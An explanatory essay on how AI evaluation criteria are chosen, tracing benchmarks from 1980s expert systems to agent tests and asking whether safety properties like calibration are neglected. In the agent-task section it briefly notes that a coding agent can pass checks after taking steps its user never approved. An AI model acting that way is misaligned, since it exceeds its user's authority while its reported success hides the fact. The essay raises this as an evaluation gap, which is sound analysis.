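# How evaluation criteria for AI systems are chosen, and whether safety properties are neglected

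## What is an evaluation criterion, and when is one neglected?

AI evaluation means measuring how artificial intelligence systems perform and behave. Most of it now concerns large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks for their users. Developers evaluate a model while they train it and publish some of the results when they release it. Customers, academics and governments read those results, and some run their own tests. An evaluation criterion is a property by which any of these groups judges a system, such as accuracy, the refusal of harmful requests, or calibration (how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right).

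Evaluators can't measure every property of an AI system, so they have to choose some. One worry is that they favour qualities in which successful models already excel, and that properties important to safety get less attention as a result. This hypothesis is hard to test because evaluators can have good reasons for leaving a criterion out.

### Benchmarks and what they measure

AI systems are usually evaluated with benchmarks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community adopts together as a shared way to compare methods. The metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a single number. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to distinguish the phenomenon of interest, the task and the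 metric. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only when the final answer agrees with the reference.

A test suite is a collection of benchmarks that people use together, such as GLUE, which combines several tests of English language understanding. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, for example, ranks coding agents by how many real software problems they fix.

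A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BBQ, a test of social bias. The model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype or may just reason badly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that 53.4% offered at least some evidence of construct validity.

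Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that leading models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, the difference that chance alone would typically produce. They call this ratio $R$ and compute an index $S = \exp(-R^2)$, which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error.

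Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on 10,000 questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of a test's size in their calculation, so they would treat this one as having 100 questions. The standard error is then about 4.4 percentage points and their saturation index about 0.82, which they class as high. With all 10,000 questions counted, the index drops to nearly zero. In their own sensitivity check, using the full test sizes changes the order of the benchmarks little, but only 18% of them stay in the same saturation band. Their main result, that nearly half of 60 benchmarks are saturated, therefore deserves less trust than their ranking of benchmarks by saturation.

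They also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are equally hard to tell apart but their scores are not near the test's ceiling. Stagnation can mean that the models share a limitation, or that the test is noisy or insensitive.

### Capability, propensity and safety

A capability is what a model can do when given a task, while a propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as flattering the user. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that assigns staff to jobs. The system may be able to find the most productive allocation but still choose worse ones because it favours workers of a certain age or gender.

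The two also behave differently as quantities. In the standard statistical model of exams, a test-taker of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1 and $a$ sets its steepness. More ability always helps. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

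$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Success is likely only when the propensity $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. For example, a model might choose among \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30 and a 1% chance of \$500, which are worth \$10, \$15 and \$5 on average. A reckless model takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the certain \$10. Choosing the best option, the 50% chance, requires a level of caution between the two.

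This matters for the neglect hypothesis because a capability score has a built-in direction and many propensities do not. As successive models grow more able, their propensities could move into the ideal band or past it. Training may push them towards the band, so a propensity score can still rise with capability, but this is not guaranteed. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues deliberately shifted the propensities of six model families and found that propensities and capabilities together predicted performance better than either did alone, so an evaluator who drops the propensity tests loses information.

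The properties usually at issue are honesty, calibration, resistance to misuse, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), fairness and acceptance of human oversight, but writers define "safety" differently. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) includes any effort to prevent or mitigate harm from AI, which brings in bias and toxic language. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and the law firm BCLP notes that the Code's examples of risky propensities include discriminatory bias and misalignment with human intent. Desai and colleagues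 count over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, among their seven safety concepts. The number of safety properties found to be neglected therefore depends on the definition used.

### Comparing two rankings

Much of the evidence about neglect comes from ranking the same models twice, on two different tests, and asking how far the rankings agree. The common measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$ (rho). For $n$ models with no ties,

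$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6D}{n^3 - n}$$

where $D$ comes from taking the gap between each model's two ranks, squaring it, and adding up the squares. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values near 0. Take five models that finish 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another. The squares add up to $D = 4$, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Where models tie, analysts give them the average of the ranks they share and compute an ordinary correlation on the ranks.

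*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method of adding stricter checks to SWE-bench Verified. The new ranking of 30 coding agents had a correlation of 0.79 with the old one, compared with 0.98 for an earlier method of strengthening the tests. Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.42 between tests of refusal and tests of over-refusal, meaning that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too.

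*A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) points out that the measure depends on how many methods are ranked, and that it counts a swap at the top the same as a swap at the bottom. If the best two of five models change places, $\rho$ falls to 0.9. If the best two of fifty do so, it stays above 0.999, although the winner has changed. The measure also ignores the size of the gaps between models, so on a saturated test it may compare orderings that are mostly due to luck.

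To judge whether a criterion is neglected, researchers usually compare how a benchmark ranks models with how a general capability score ranks them. This score is a single number that summarises a model's results on many capability benchmarks. The rank correlation between the score and the benchmark is called the benchmark's capabilities correlation. Research on safetywashing, which means presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety, relies on this correlation.

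### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis is that evaluators keep a criterion when scores on it have tracked past success, so properties that never tracked success are given less weight, however important they are. This could happen without anyone intending it, if the builders of a test suite prefer tests that other people already report or discard tests whose scores do not rise with scale.

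The hypothesis predicts that criteria with a low capabilities correlation will disappear more often than equally important criteria with a higher one, provided the tests for both are equally reliable and affordable and still separate models. If they disappear no more often, the hypothesis is wrong.

Some studies select benchmarks by past adoption. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) draws part of its sample from the headline capability tables in five developers' release reports and keeps only benchmarks that at least two of the reports cite. Akhtar and colleagues require a benchmark taken from developers' reports to appear in at least five. These rules are sensible for studying influential tests, but both exclude a new safety test that only one developer uses, and the first also excludes any test that appears only in a safety table. A test can be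 popular without its scores correlating with capability, so the rules support the hypothesis only if developers adopted the popular tests because the scores rose with capability.

Neglect can take three forms, each needing a different remedy. In the first, no test exists, so someone would have to invent one. Yu and colleagues classified 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for risks researchers had already defined, while two test for entirely unforeseen ones.

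In other cases a test exists, but evaluators do not select it or do not report it. Desai and colleagues checked eleven commercial model releases from April 2025 to March 2026 for the benchmarks in their sample. Eight releases reported MMLU, a broad knowledge test, or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Four reported at least one of the sample's safety benchmarks. Developers may well have used safety tests from outside the sample, so these counts do not cover all of a company's safety work.

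Finally, a developer may report a result that affects no decision. A company could publish a sycophancy score with every release and ship the same model whatever the score was. To detect this, an observer needs a record of what the developer did after seeing the result, such as delaying the release, retraining the model, or doing nothing. The EU Code is meant to tie results to decisions. CSET describes a process that developers must repeat until the risk is acceptable in every category they have identified.

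### Other reasons a criterion may be missing

Noise is the rival explanation most easily mistaken for neglect, because random error pulls any correlation towards zero and makes an unreliable safety test look as if it measures something independent of capability. If a second run of the test ranks the models in much the same order, the test is measuring something stable, and noise is a poor reason for dropping it. Desai and colleagues made a similar check by comparing their model rankings with those from HELM, an older collection of model results. The rankings agreed fairly well on ten shared benchmarks, with a mean correlation of 0.74. The mean correlation was 0.25 on four others, where the answer format had interfered with scoring, and they left those four out. Benchmark papers seldom include the information needed for such a check. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% used uncertainty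 estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The US standards institute NIST has since published statistical methods for estimating that uncertainty.

Evaluators can also reasonably retire a saturated test. If saturation was the reason, the leading models should have been scoring close together near the maximum when the test was dropped, and evaluators who still cared about the property should have moved to a harder test of it, much as MMLU-Pro followed MMLU. A safety test that is dropped without a successor while models' scores still differ widely fits the hypothesis of neglect better.

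Cost also affects which criteria are tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, tells testers to consider the cost of human labour and computing when they choose a benchmark. It also warns that automated grading creates pressure to test whatever a machine can easily score. Many questions of honesty or manipulation need human judgement, so cost alone could reduce the number of safety tests. To check whether cost is the reason, one would compare tests that cost about the same. Cost would not explain the gap if evaluators kept paying for expensive capability tests while letting cheap safety tests lapse.

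Some properties may matter little, and leaving them out is then good judgement. Importance therefore has to be measured separately from how often people run the test. As one part of such a measure, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, they estimate about one unrefused request concerning self-harm in every 100,000 queries and about seven involving hateful or toxic content, although its refusal rates for the two were close (97.8% and 95.1%). This estimate leaves out severity, so a rare catastrophe would need separate treatment. Legal duties to assess a risk and records of actual harm are also evidence of importance. A missing criterion supports the hypothesis of neglect when strong evidence of its importance was available at the time.

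The last possibility is that someone assesses the property somewhere less visible. A release announcement may omit a result that appears in the system card, the developer's longer technical document on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The International Network's guide excludes propensity evaluations and adversarial testing of safeguards from its scope, but describes them as important and notes that future publications may cover them. Anyone who read only that guide would underestimate how much the Network's members care about propensities. Searching system cards, government evaluations and independent audits before declaring a criterion absent helps avoid this mistake. If a result found there has changed a decision, the criterion carries weight even if the announcement barely mentions it.

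## How have the criteria for judging AI changed since the 1980s?

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the best-known practical AI programs were expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Their builders cared a good deal about whether a program could explain its conclusions. From the late 1980s, researchers came to judge systems mainly by their accuracy on shared tests.

### Explanation in expert systems

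In the 1970s, a team at Stanford University developed MYCIN, which advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by the team, describes the ability to explain and defend advice as an early performance goal. But the idea emerged gradually, and the team could not later recall when anyone had first stated it.

MYCIN's explanation feature began partly as a debugging aid. Every question put to a user came from a rule the program was evaluating, so developer Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule in the programming language LISP. The team then added an English translation so that physicians could read it. Randall Davis later replaced the command with WHY. A physician could type WHY repeatedly to follow the reasoning up to the program's main goal, or HOW to follow other branches down.

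Gorry, a researcher at MIT, influenced the MYCIN team. His group had built a program for diagnosing kidney failure that made good decisions, but he argued in 1973 that experts could use and improve such a program only if it explained its reasons in terms they understood. He treated explanation as a criterion separate from accuracy. The MYCIN team later surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a clinical advice program.

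MYCIN's explanations could show which rule the program had applied but not why the rule was medically sound, because the program didn't contain that knowledge. The field also had no common scale for comparing different programs' explanations.

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how investment in expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s. Specialists had to write every rule by hand, and a missing rule could produce absurd results, as when a medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system. Explanation became a less important criterion as expert systems, which made it easy, gave way to statistical programs with no readable rules to display. The physicians' survey gives no reason to think users had stopped wanting explanations.

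### The common task method

In the 1980s, AI funders had weak ways of telling whether a project was working. The main US funder was DARPA, the military's research agency, which gave large grants to a few elite groups with few conditions. According to Koch and Peterson, its programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they watched how nervous a speaker looked and how the other grantees reacted.

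Church and Hestness (2019) recall in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that, at the end of each round of funding, researchers would declare their problems solved and propose something more ambitious. Before Church wrote a 1988 paper on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, people told him that the field had already solved that problem and the rest of syntax.

DARPA responded with the common task method, which researchers now call benchmarking. Koch and Peterson credit the programme manager Allen Sears with proposing it in 1985, and his colleague Charles Wayne with organising the first contest in 1987. Church and Hestness credit Wayne with restarting the funding, and believe that no programme without evaluation could have won US funding at the time. According to a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the method was originally meant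 to guard against fraud.

The organisers set a task, gave every team the same data, and held back a separate set for testing. They used a fixed rule to score the output of each team's system, then ranked the teams by score. Researchers also had to share their methods, so everyone could start the next round from the winner's approach.

In speech recognition the usual metric is the word error rate:

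$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of wrong words in the transcript, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of extra words, and $N$ the number of words spoken. Suppose a caller says "show flights from Boston to Denver on Monday morning please". A system that writes "Austin" for "Boston" makes one error in ten words, a rate of 10%. A system that leaves out "please" also scores 10%, although only the first error would send the caller to the wrong airport. The people who ran the early contests knew that their word score counted harmless and serious errors equally.

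The 1987 contest had two entrants, a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from BBN Technologies. A hidden Markov model estimates the most probable sequence of words behind a sequence of sounds. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly, then won decisively the following year, when five more teams took part.

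DARPA settled on word accuracy before statistical methods had won anything, because it wanted measurable returns on tasks of military and commercial use. That choice then helped decide which method would win. This order of events counts against the simplest version of the neglect hypothesis, in which evaluators choose criteria that match the strengths of an existing winner.

The method spread quickly. The Linguistic Data Consortium opened in 1992 because a shortage of shareable data was holding back language research (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022, *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*). David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of machine learning datasets online for anyone to download. Church and Hestness remember that language-processing papers rarely had an evaluation section in the early 1990s but usually did ten years later.

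Much of the case for benchmarking rests on this period. Church expected a cold reception for his 1988 paper because its subject was supposedly solved, but the audience welcomed a program that worked and could hold up under a credible test. Researchers could no longer just declare a problem solved. Reviewers who had favoured papers from their own school of thought now had numbers to consider for papers from any school. According to the AAAS abstract, common tasks also helped newcomers enter the field and researchers communicate quickly.

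Early machine learning researchers still judged programs on more than accuracy. Koch and Peterson note that papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave researchers a reason to build programs that learned from little data. One leading theory of the 1990s tied good prediction to simplicity, and another required algorithms to run efficiently. Because data and computing power were scarce, several kinds of model reached similar accuracy, so researchers could choose between them on other grounds, such as how easily a person could interpret the result.

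### ImageNet and the narrowing of research

That balance ended with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its annual contest ran from 2010 to 2017, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), and by 2012 entrants had about 1.3 million images to learn from. Organisers counted an answer as wrong if a program's five best guesses did not include the correct label. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got 15.3% of images wrong, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

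AlexNet contained little new theory. Koch and Peterson describe it as nearly identical in design to LeNet, a network from 1989, but far larger, with 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000. Its developers could train a network that large because they ran it on graphics chips. After 2012, researchers therefore gave more weight to scalability, meaning how much a method improves with more data and computing. AlexNet's method could make better use of the chips than other methods of the time, an advantage that some researchers call the hardware lottery.

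Data efficiency, simplicity, theoretical guarantees and ease of interpretation all came to matter less. When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted an award at the NeurIPS conference in 2017, they compared deep learning to alchemy because researchers understood so little about why it worked. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, replied that it made no sense to prefer weaker methods just because theorists could analyse them. Rahimi and Recht gave more weight to understanding as a criterion, and LeCun to measured performance.

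Koch and Peterson call the outcome an "epistemic monoculture", a field organised around one line of research and one measure of quality. They interviewed 45 people and used 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 to estimate publication rates for five kinds of method. Work on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while work on the other methods stayed roughly level. Because the field was growing fast, the other methods' share of it shrank, even though researchers had not abandoned them outright.

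One paper argues that benchmarking contributed because the safest way to publish was to improve slightly on the current best model. A later paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, makes the same argument and adds that accuracy contests favoured large networks, which in turn were so opaque that reviewers found it harder to judge them by anything except accuracy.

The interviews and publication counts fit this account, but they can't separate the effect of benchmarking from other causes. Cheap graphics chips, internet-scale data and heavy corporate investment arrived in the same years, and Koch and Peterson treat all three as major factors. Deep learning also worked better on the tasks that funders and companies cared about, which would have attracted researchers under almost any system of evaluation.

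Defenders of benchmarks see 2012 as evidence that benchmarks are useful. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma and says it took striking results on a widely understood benchmark to start changing minds. Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* accepts the ethical objections to benchmarks but still calls benchmarks an undeniable driver of progress. Statistics textbooks advise researchers to lock test data away, but machine learning researchers put it online and competed over it for years, and Hardt was surprised that this worked.

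Wilson's point is strong when applied to methods. In 1987 and again in 2012, a shared score let an unfashionable method beat an established one. The score did not help unfashionable properties in the same way. A classifier that explained its answers well but made more mistakes could not win at ImageNet, because nobody scored explanations. Koch and Peterson's evidence that methods narrowed is therefore open to dispute, but the narrowing of criteria follows from the rules of the contest.

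### How few datasets and institutions supply the tests

If most researchers use the same few datasets, the people who build those datasets strongly influence what the field measures. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how concentrated dataset use was, using data from Papers With Code, a website run by Facebook's AI researchers that recorded which papers used which datasets. Their main analysis covered 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets in 26,691 papers, which they grouped into 133 tasks such as sentiment analysis and facial recognition.

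For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for income inequality. If dataset $i$ has $x_i$ uses, and the $n$ datasets in a task have $\bar{x}$ uses on average, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

They multiplied this by $n/(n-1)$ to correct for small samples. A value of 0 means researchers use all the datasets equally, and 1 means they all use the same one. For a task with four datasets, one used seven times and the others once each, the formula gives 0.45 and the correction raises it to 0.60.

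That was the median across tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker in language processing, where its direction varied somewhat with the statistical model used.

Datasets from just twelve institutions also accounted for more than half of all use, according to Koch's summary of the study, *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled* (2023). On average, researchers borrowed a dataset from another task 53% of the time, even though most tasks had datasets of their own. One reason is that a good dataset can cost millions of dollars. Koch also gave a social reason in an interview for AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). A researcher may know of a more suitable dataset but choose a famous one so that reviewers take the paper seriously.

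This habit can continue even after a defect is known. Two popular facial recognition datasets, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, contained people's faces without their consent, and their creators withdrew them. Researchers kept using both long afterwards, partly because the withdrawals attracted little publicity.

*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) found that influence over language model benchmarks was also heavily concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.89 across 424 institutions. Model production was much less concentrated. The 0.89 figure is not directly comparable with the coefficients from Koch and colleagues, who counted uses of datasets, so the two studies can't show whether concentration has increased since 2020.

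All of these figures describe datasets and institutions rather than criteria, and a field could score accuracy, calibration and fairness on a single dataset. Koch also stresses that the study measured a risk and did not test whether concentration had distorted research or harmed anyone. The most useful finding for the neglect hypothesis is that researchers habitually choose tests because they are well known, which puts new tests of neglected properties at a disadvantage.

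### Language benchmarks and the speed of saturation

After ImageNet, the most prominent tests moved to language. GLUE, released in 2018, averaged a model's scores on nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models passed its human baseline in about a year, and the organisers replaced it with the harder SuperGLUE. SuperGLUE included a test for gender bias in how models interpret pronouns, but reported the result separately from the average score. A team could therefore reach the top of the leaderboard regardless of how its model did on the bias test.

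MMLU followed in 2020, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to physics. GLUE had allowed developers to train a model on each task before testing it, but MMLU provided only a few sample questions, or none. Breadth of knowledge therefore became more important, as developers now wanted one model that could handle any subject.

| Benchmark | Introduced | How scores rose | Position in 2026 |
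|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (telephone speech) | 1992 | Microsoft reported human-level error in 2016 | Mainly of historical interest |
| ImageNet contest | 2010 | Winning error fell from 28% to about 2% in 2017 | Contest over; researchers still use the images |
| GLUE | 2018 | Models passed the human baseline in 2019 | Superseded |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | Models passed the human baseline by January 2021 | Superseded |
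| MMLU | 2020 | 44% in 2020, 86% in March 2023 | Near its ceiling, but developers still report it or MMLU-Pro |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | 33% in August 2024, 81% in November 2025 | Public leaderboard continues; OpenAI stopped reporting it in February |

Switchboard lasted 24 years and the ImageNet contest seven, but none of the later tests separated the leading models for more than a few years. The human baselines need some care. Church and Hestness note that speech systems on Switchboard disagreed with the reference transcript about as often as people disagreed with one another, but made mistakes no person would make. They also describe a large gap between results on academic tests and performance on the tasks sponsors wanted done.

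Researchers have responded to saturation by writing more tests. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) surveyed papers from 22 conferences and found that the share presenting a dataset or benchmark rose from 10% in 2022 to 18% in 2025, though the 2025 data are incomplete. Researchers still relied heavily on a few familiar tests, and use of MMLU and the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH rose sharply from 2023.

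Critics object that small gains on these tests may mean little. *Position* (2026) argues that the field should value ideas over leaderboard results. It collects evidence that the winner often depends on which test set an evaluator picks, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported improvement. This evidence weakens the claim that benchmarks make progress cumulative, though it matters less for results like AlexNet's, where the lead was over ten percentage points.

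### HELM's seven metrics

In 2022 researchers at Stanford tried to widen the criteria. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) criticised earlier benchmarks for concentrating on accuracy and leaving other properties, if they appeared at all, to separate datasets. The researchers scored models on seven properties side by side: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

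"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" used 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions or summarising news, and applied as many of its seven metrics to each as made sense, covering 98 of the 112 possible combinations. To test robustness, it added typing errors and similar changes to the questions and checked whether the answers got worse. To test fairness, it changed the dialect or the names and gender of the people mentioned. It also used an automated classifier to detect toxic text, measured how evenly a model's writing mentioned different social groups, and recorded how long the model took to respond.

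Calibration shows most clearly what accuracy leaves out. The HELM team sorted a model's answers into groups by the probability that the model assigned to them, and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - c_b|$$

In this formula, $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $a_b$ is the share of the group's answers that are correct, and $c_b$ is the model's average confidence in them. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 42 right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. Its confidence is 20 points too high in the first group and matches its accuracy in the second, so the error is $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. A second model might also get 66 answers right but state 66% confidence every time, for an error of zero. The two models would tie on an accuracy leaderboard, although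 a user could rely on only the second model's confidence.

HELM also made test coverage more even. Developers had been choosing their own tests, and the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios. HELM tested 30 models under the same conditions and raised that average to 96%.

The results gave mixed support to the idea that each property needs its own score. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were correlated across models, partly because the team measured robustness and fairness as accuracy on altered questions. But more accurate models were better calibrated in some scenarios and worse in others, so dropping calibration would have lost more information than dropping robustness or fairness.

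HELM's design was harder to maintain than a single score. A table with seven metrics doesn't show which model is best overall, and measuring calibration requires the probabilities behind a model's answers, which a developer can withhold. By 2026 the original results served mainly as a historical record.

### Agent tasks

From 2024, developers gave more weight to tests of agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps to finish a job. In SWE-bench, an agent receives the code of a real software project and a report of a fault, and has to edit the code to fix it. Evaluators then run automatic checks to see whether the fault is fixed and whether the parts that worked before still work. When SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, the best model fixed about 2% of the faults. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers had selected for their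 clear descriptions and fair checks.

This move gave more weight to finishing a useful piece of work and less to answering isolated questions. The result is also closer to what a customer pays for, which partly answers the complaint about the gap between academic tests and real tasks. But a pass still reflects only what the checks cover. An agent can pass with code that people find hard to maintain, or after taking steps that its user never approved. As with the word error rate, evaluators have to look for such faults separately.

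The checks were also imperfect, so stricter ones could change the ranking of agents on SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, it cited faulty checks and signs that models had seen the solutions in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder test of the same ability. Evaluators had similarly moved from GLUE to SuperGLUE and from MMLU to MMLU-Pro. In each case, they replaced a test that was no longer useful but continued to judge models on the capability it measured.

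## Why might criteria come to resemble the models that last succeeded?

There are several proposed explanations for why evaluators' criteria might stay close to the strengths of whatever succeeded last. Some concern the standards scientists learn or the hardware they use, and others concern how people choose, write and check tests. One can be right even if another is wrong.

### How success changes scientific standards

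The oldest explanation comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in one of Kuhn's senses, is an achievement so impressive that a scientific community models its later work on it. Scientists who learn a paradigm pick up its theory, methods and standards together. When a new paradigm replaces an old one, the standards for a good solution often change too.

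Gravity is Kuhn's main example. Seventeenth-century physicists wanted to explain every effect by particles pushing on one another, and they dismissed talk of a stone's natural tendency to fall as empty. Newton's theory offered no such explanation of gravity, which was a serious defect by the standards of the time. Some physicists rejected it, while others, including Newton, looked for a mechanism. Nobody found one, but physicists couldn't do without the theory, and by the mid-eighteenth century almost all of them accepted attraction as a basic property of matter. When Coulomb later proposed a law of electrical attraction, physicists didn't object that it lacked a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the law's resemblance to Newton's equation even counted in its favour.

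A new paradigm can also make scientists stop asking for something the old one provided. Chemists before Lavoisier expected a theory to explain the qualities of substances, including why metals are so alike, and the phlogiston theory of combustion had some success at this. Lavoisier's theory accounted for the weights of substances in reactions but not for their qualities. For much of the nineteenth century, chemists no longer faulted a theory for failing to explain qualities. Philosophers call this kind of loss "Kuhn-loss". Kuhn thought that a new theory had to keep nearly all of its predecessor's power to solve quantitative problems, but could lose some of its power to explain. AI lost explanations in a similar way when statistical programs replaced expert systems.

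In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), Kuhn listed five standards that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (whether a theory leads to new findings). He didn't think these standards were arbitrary, but scientists can still disagree about how to apply them and which matters most. Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It was simpler in that it needed one circle per planet instead of two to explain the broad pattern of planetary motion, but calculating a planet's position took just as much work. Kuhn argued that Kepler's improvements would never have happened if nobody had found reasons other than accuracy to prefer Copernicus's theory.

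In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2019) apply a similar account to AI, arguing that types of model, such as deep learning, organise research much as Kuhn's paradigms do. On this view, once a method succeeds, newcomers learn the field by studying it and come to treat its strengths as the marks of good work, which makes a rival method with different strengths look worse than it is.

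The analogy is weakest where it moves from theories to benchmarks. Kuhn described how a community argues over explanations, but a benchmark has a fixed scoring rule, so an unfashionable method can win without persuading anyone first, as the hidden Markov model did in 1987. Some of the standards in Kuhn's examples also came back. Einstein eventually explained gravitational attraction, and chemists now explain the colours of compounds.

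In seminar notes for the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* (2011), the philosopher John Norton makes the more basic objection that Kuhn never explains why the five criteria lead to true theories. A cult could also have stable values and argue carefully about its doctrines, so Kuhn's account can't distinguish science from a cult. Kuhn did believe that later theories solve more puzzles and predict more accurately. But Norton's objection suggests judging any evaluation criterion by what it helps us find out. A calibration score, for example, is worth having if it predicts how often users will be misled, even if few developers report it.

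### What influential papers value

If success shapes a field's standards, its most influential papers should show what those standards are. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, according to a summary in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. They labelled each sentence with the values it appealed to, such as novelty or efficiency. Most sentences received more than one label, according to Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022).

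Performance was the most common value. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that it appeared in 87% of the papers in a 2021 version of the study. Generalisation (how well a method works on new data), efficiency and novelty were also common. Only 15% of the papers connected their project to a need in society, and 1% discussed how the work might do harm.

These figures fit Kuhn's account, but they don't show that past success caused the emphasis on performance. Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers and didn't compare them with less cited work. Researchers may be more likely to cite papers that report strong performance, or nearly all machine learning papers may emphasise it. Some papers in the sample may also have included little about harm because their subject was abstract.

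*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* draws on Dotan and Milli to describe a feedback loop in which an emphasis on performance steers later researchers towards performance and away from other goals. Researchers could test this by comparing papers of similar quality that emphasise different values and seeing which ones other researchers later copy.

### Ideas that suit the hardware

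A method can also look better than its rivals because it suits the available hardware and software. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins for this reason rather than because it is better.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. By 1989 researchers had the standard training algorithm, backpropagation, and the convolutional design that later won the ImageNet contest, but the field took about two more decades to accept neural networks as promising. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Ordinary processors are bad at this because data must travel through a single channel between the processor and its memory. Graphics chips, designed for video games and animation, can do many of these multiplications at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network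 that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Software had a similar effect. The main AI programming languages until the mid-1990s, LISP and Prolog, suited the logical rules of expert systems. Researchers who wanted to build neural networks mostly had to write them in lower-level languages.

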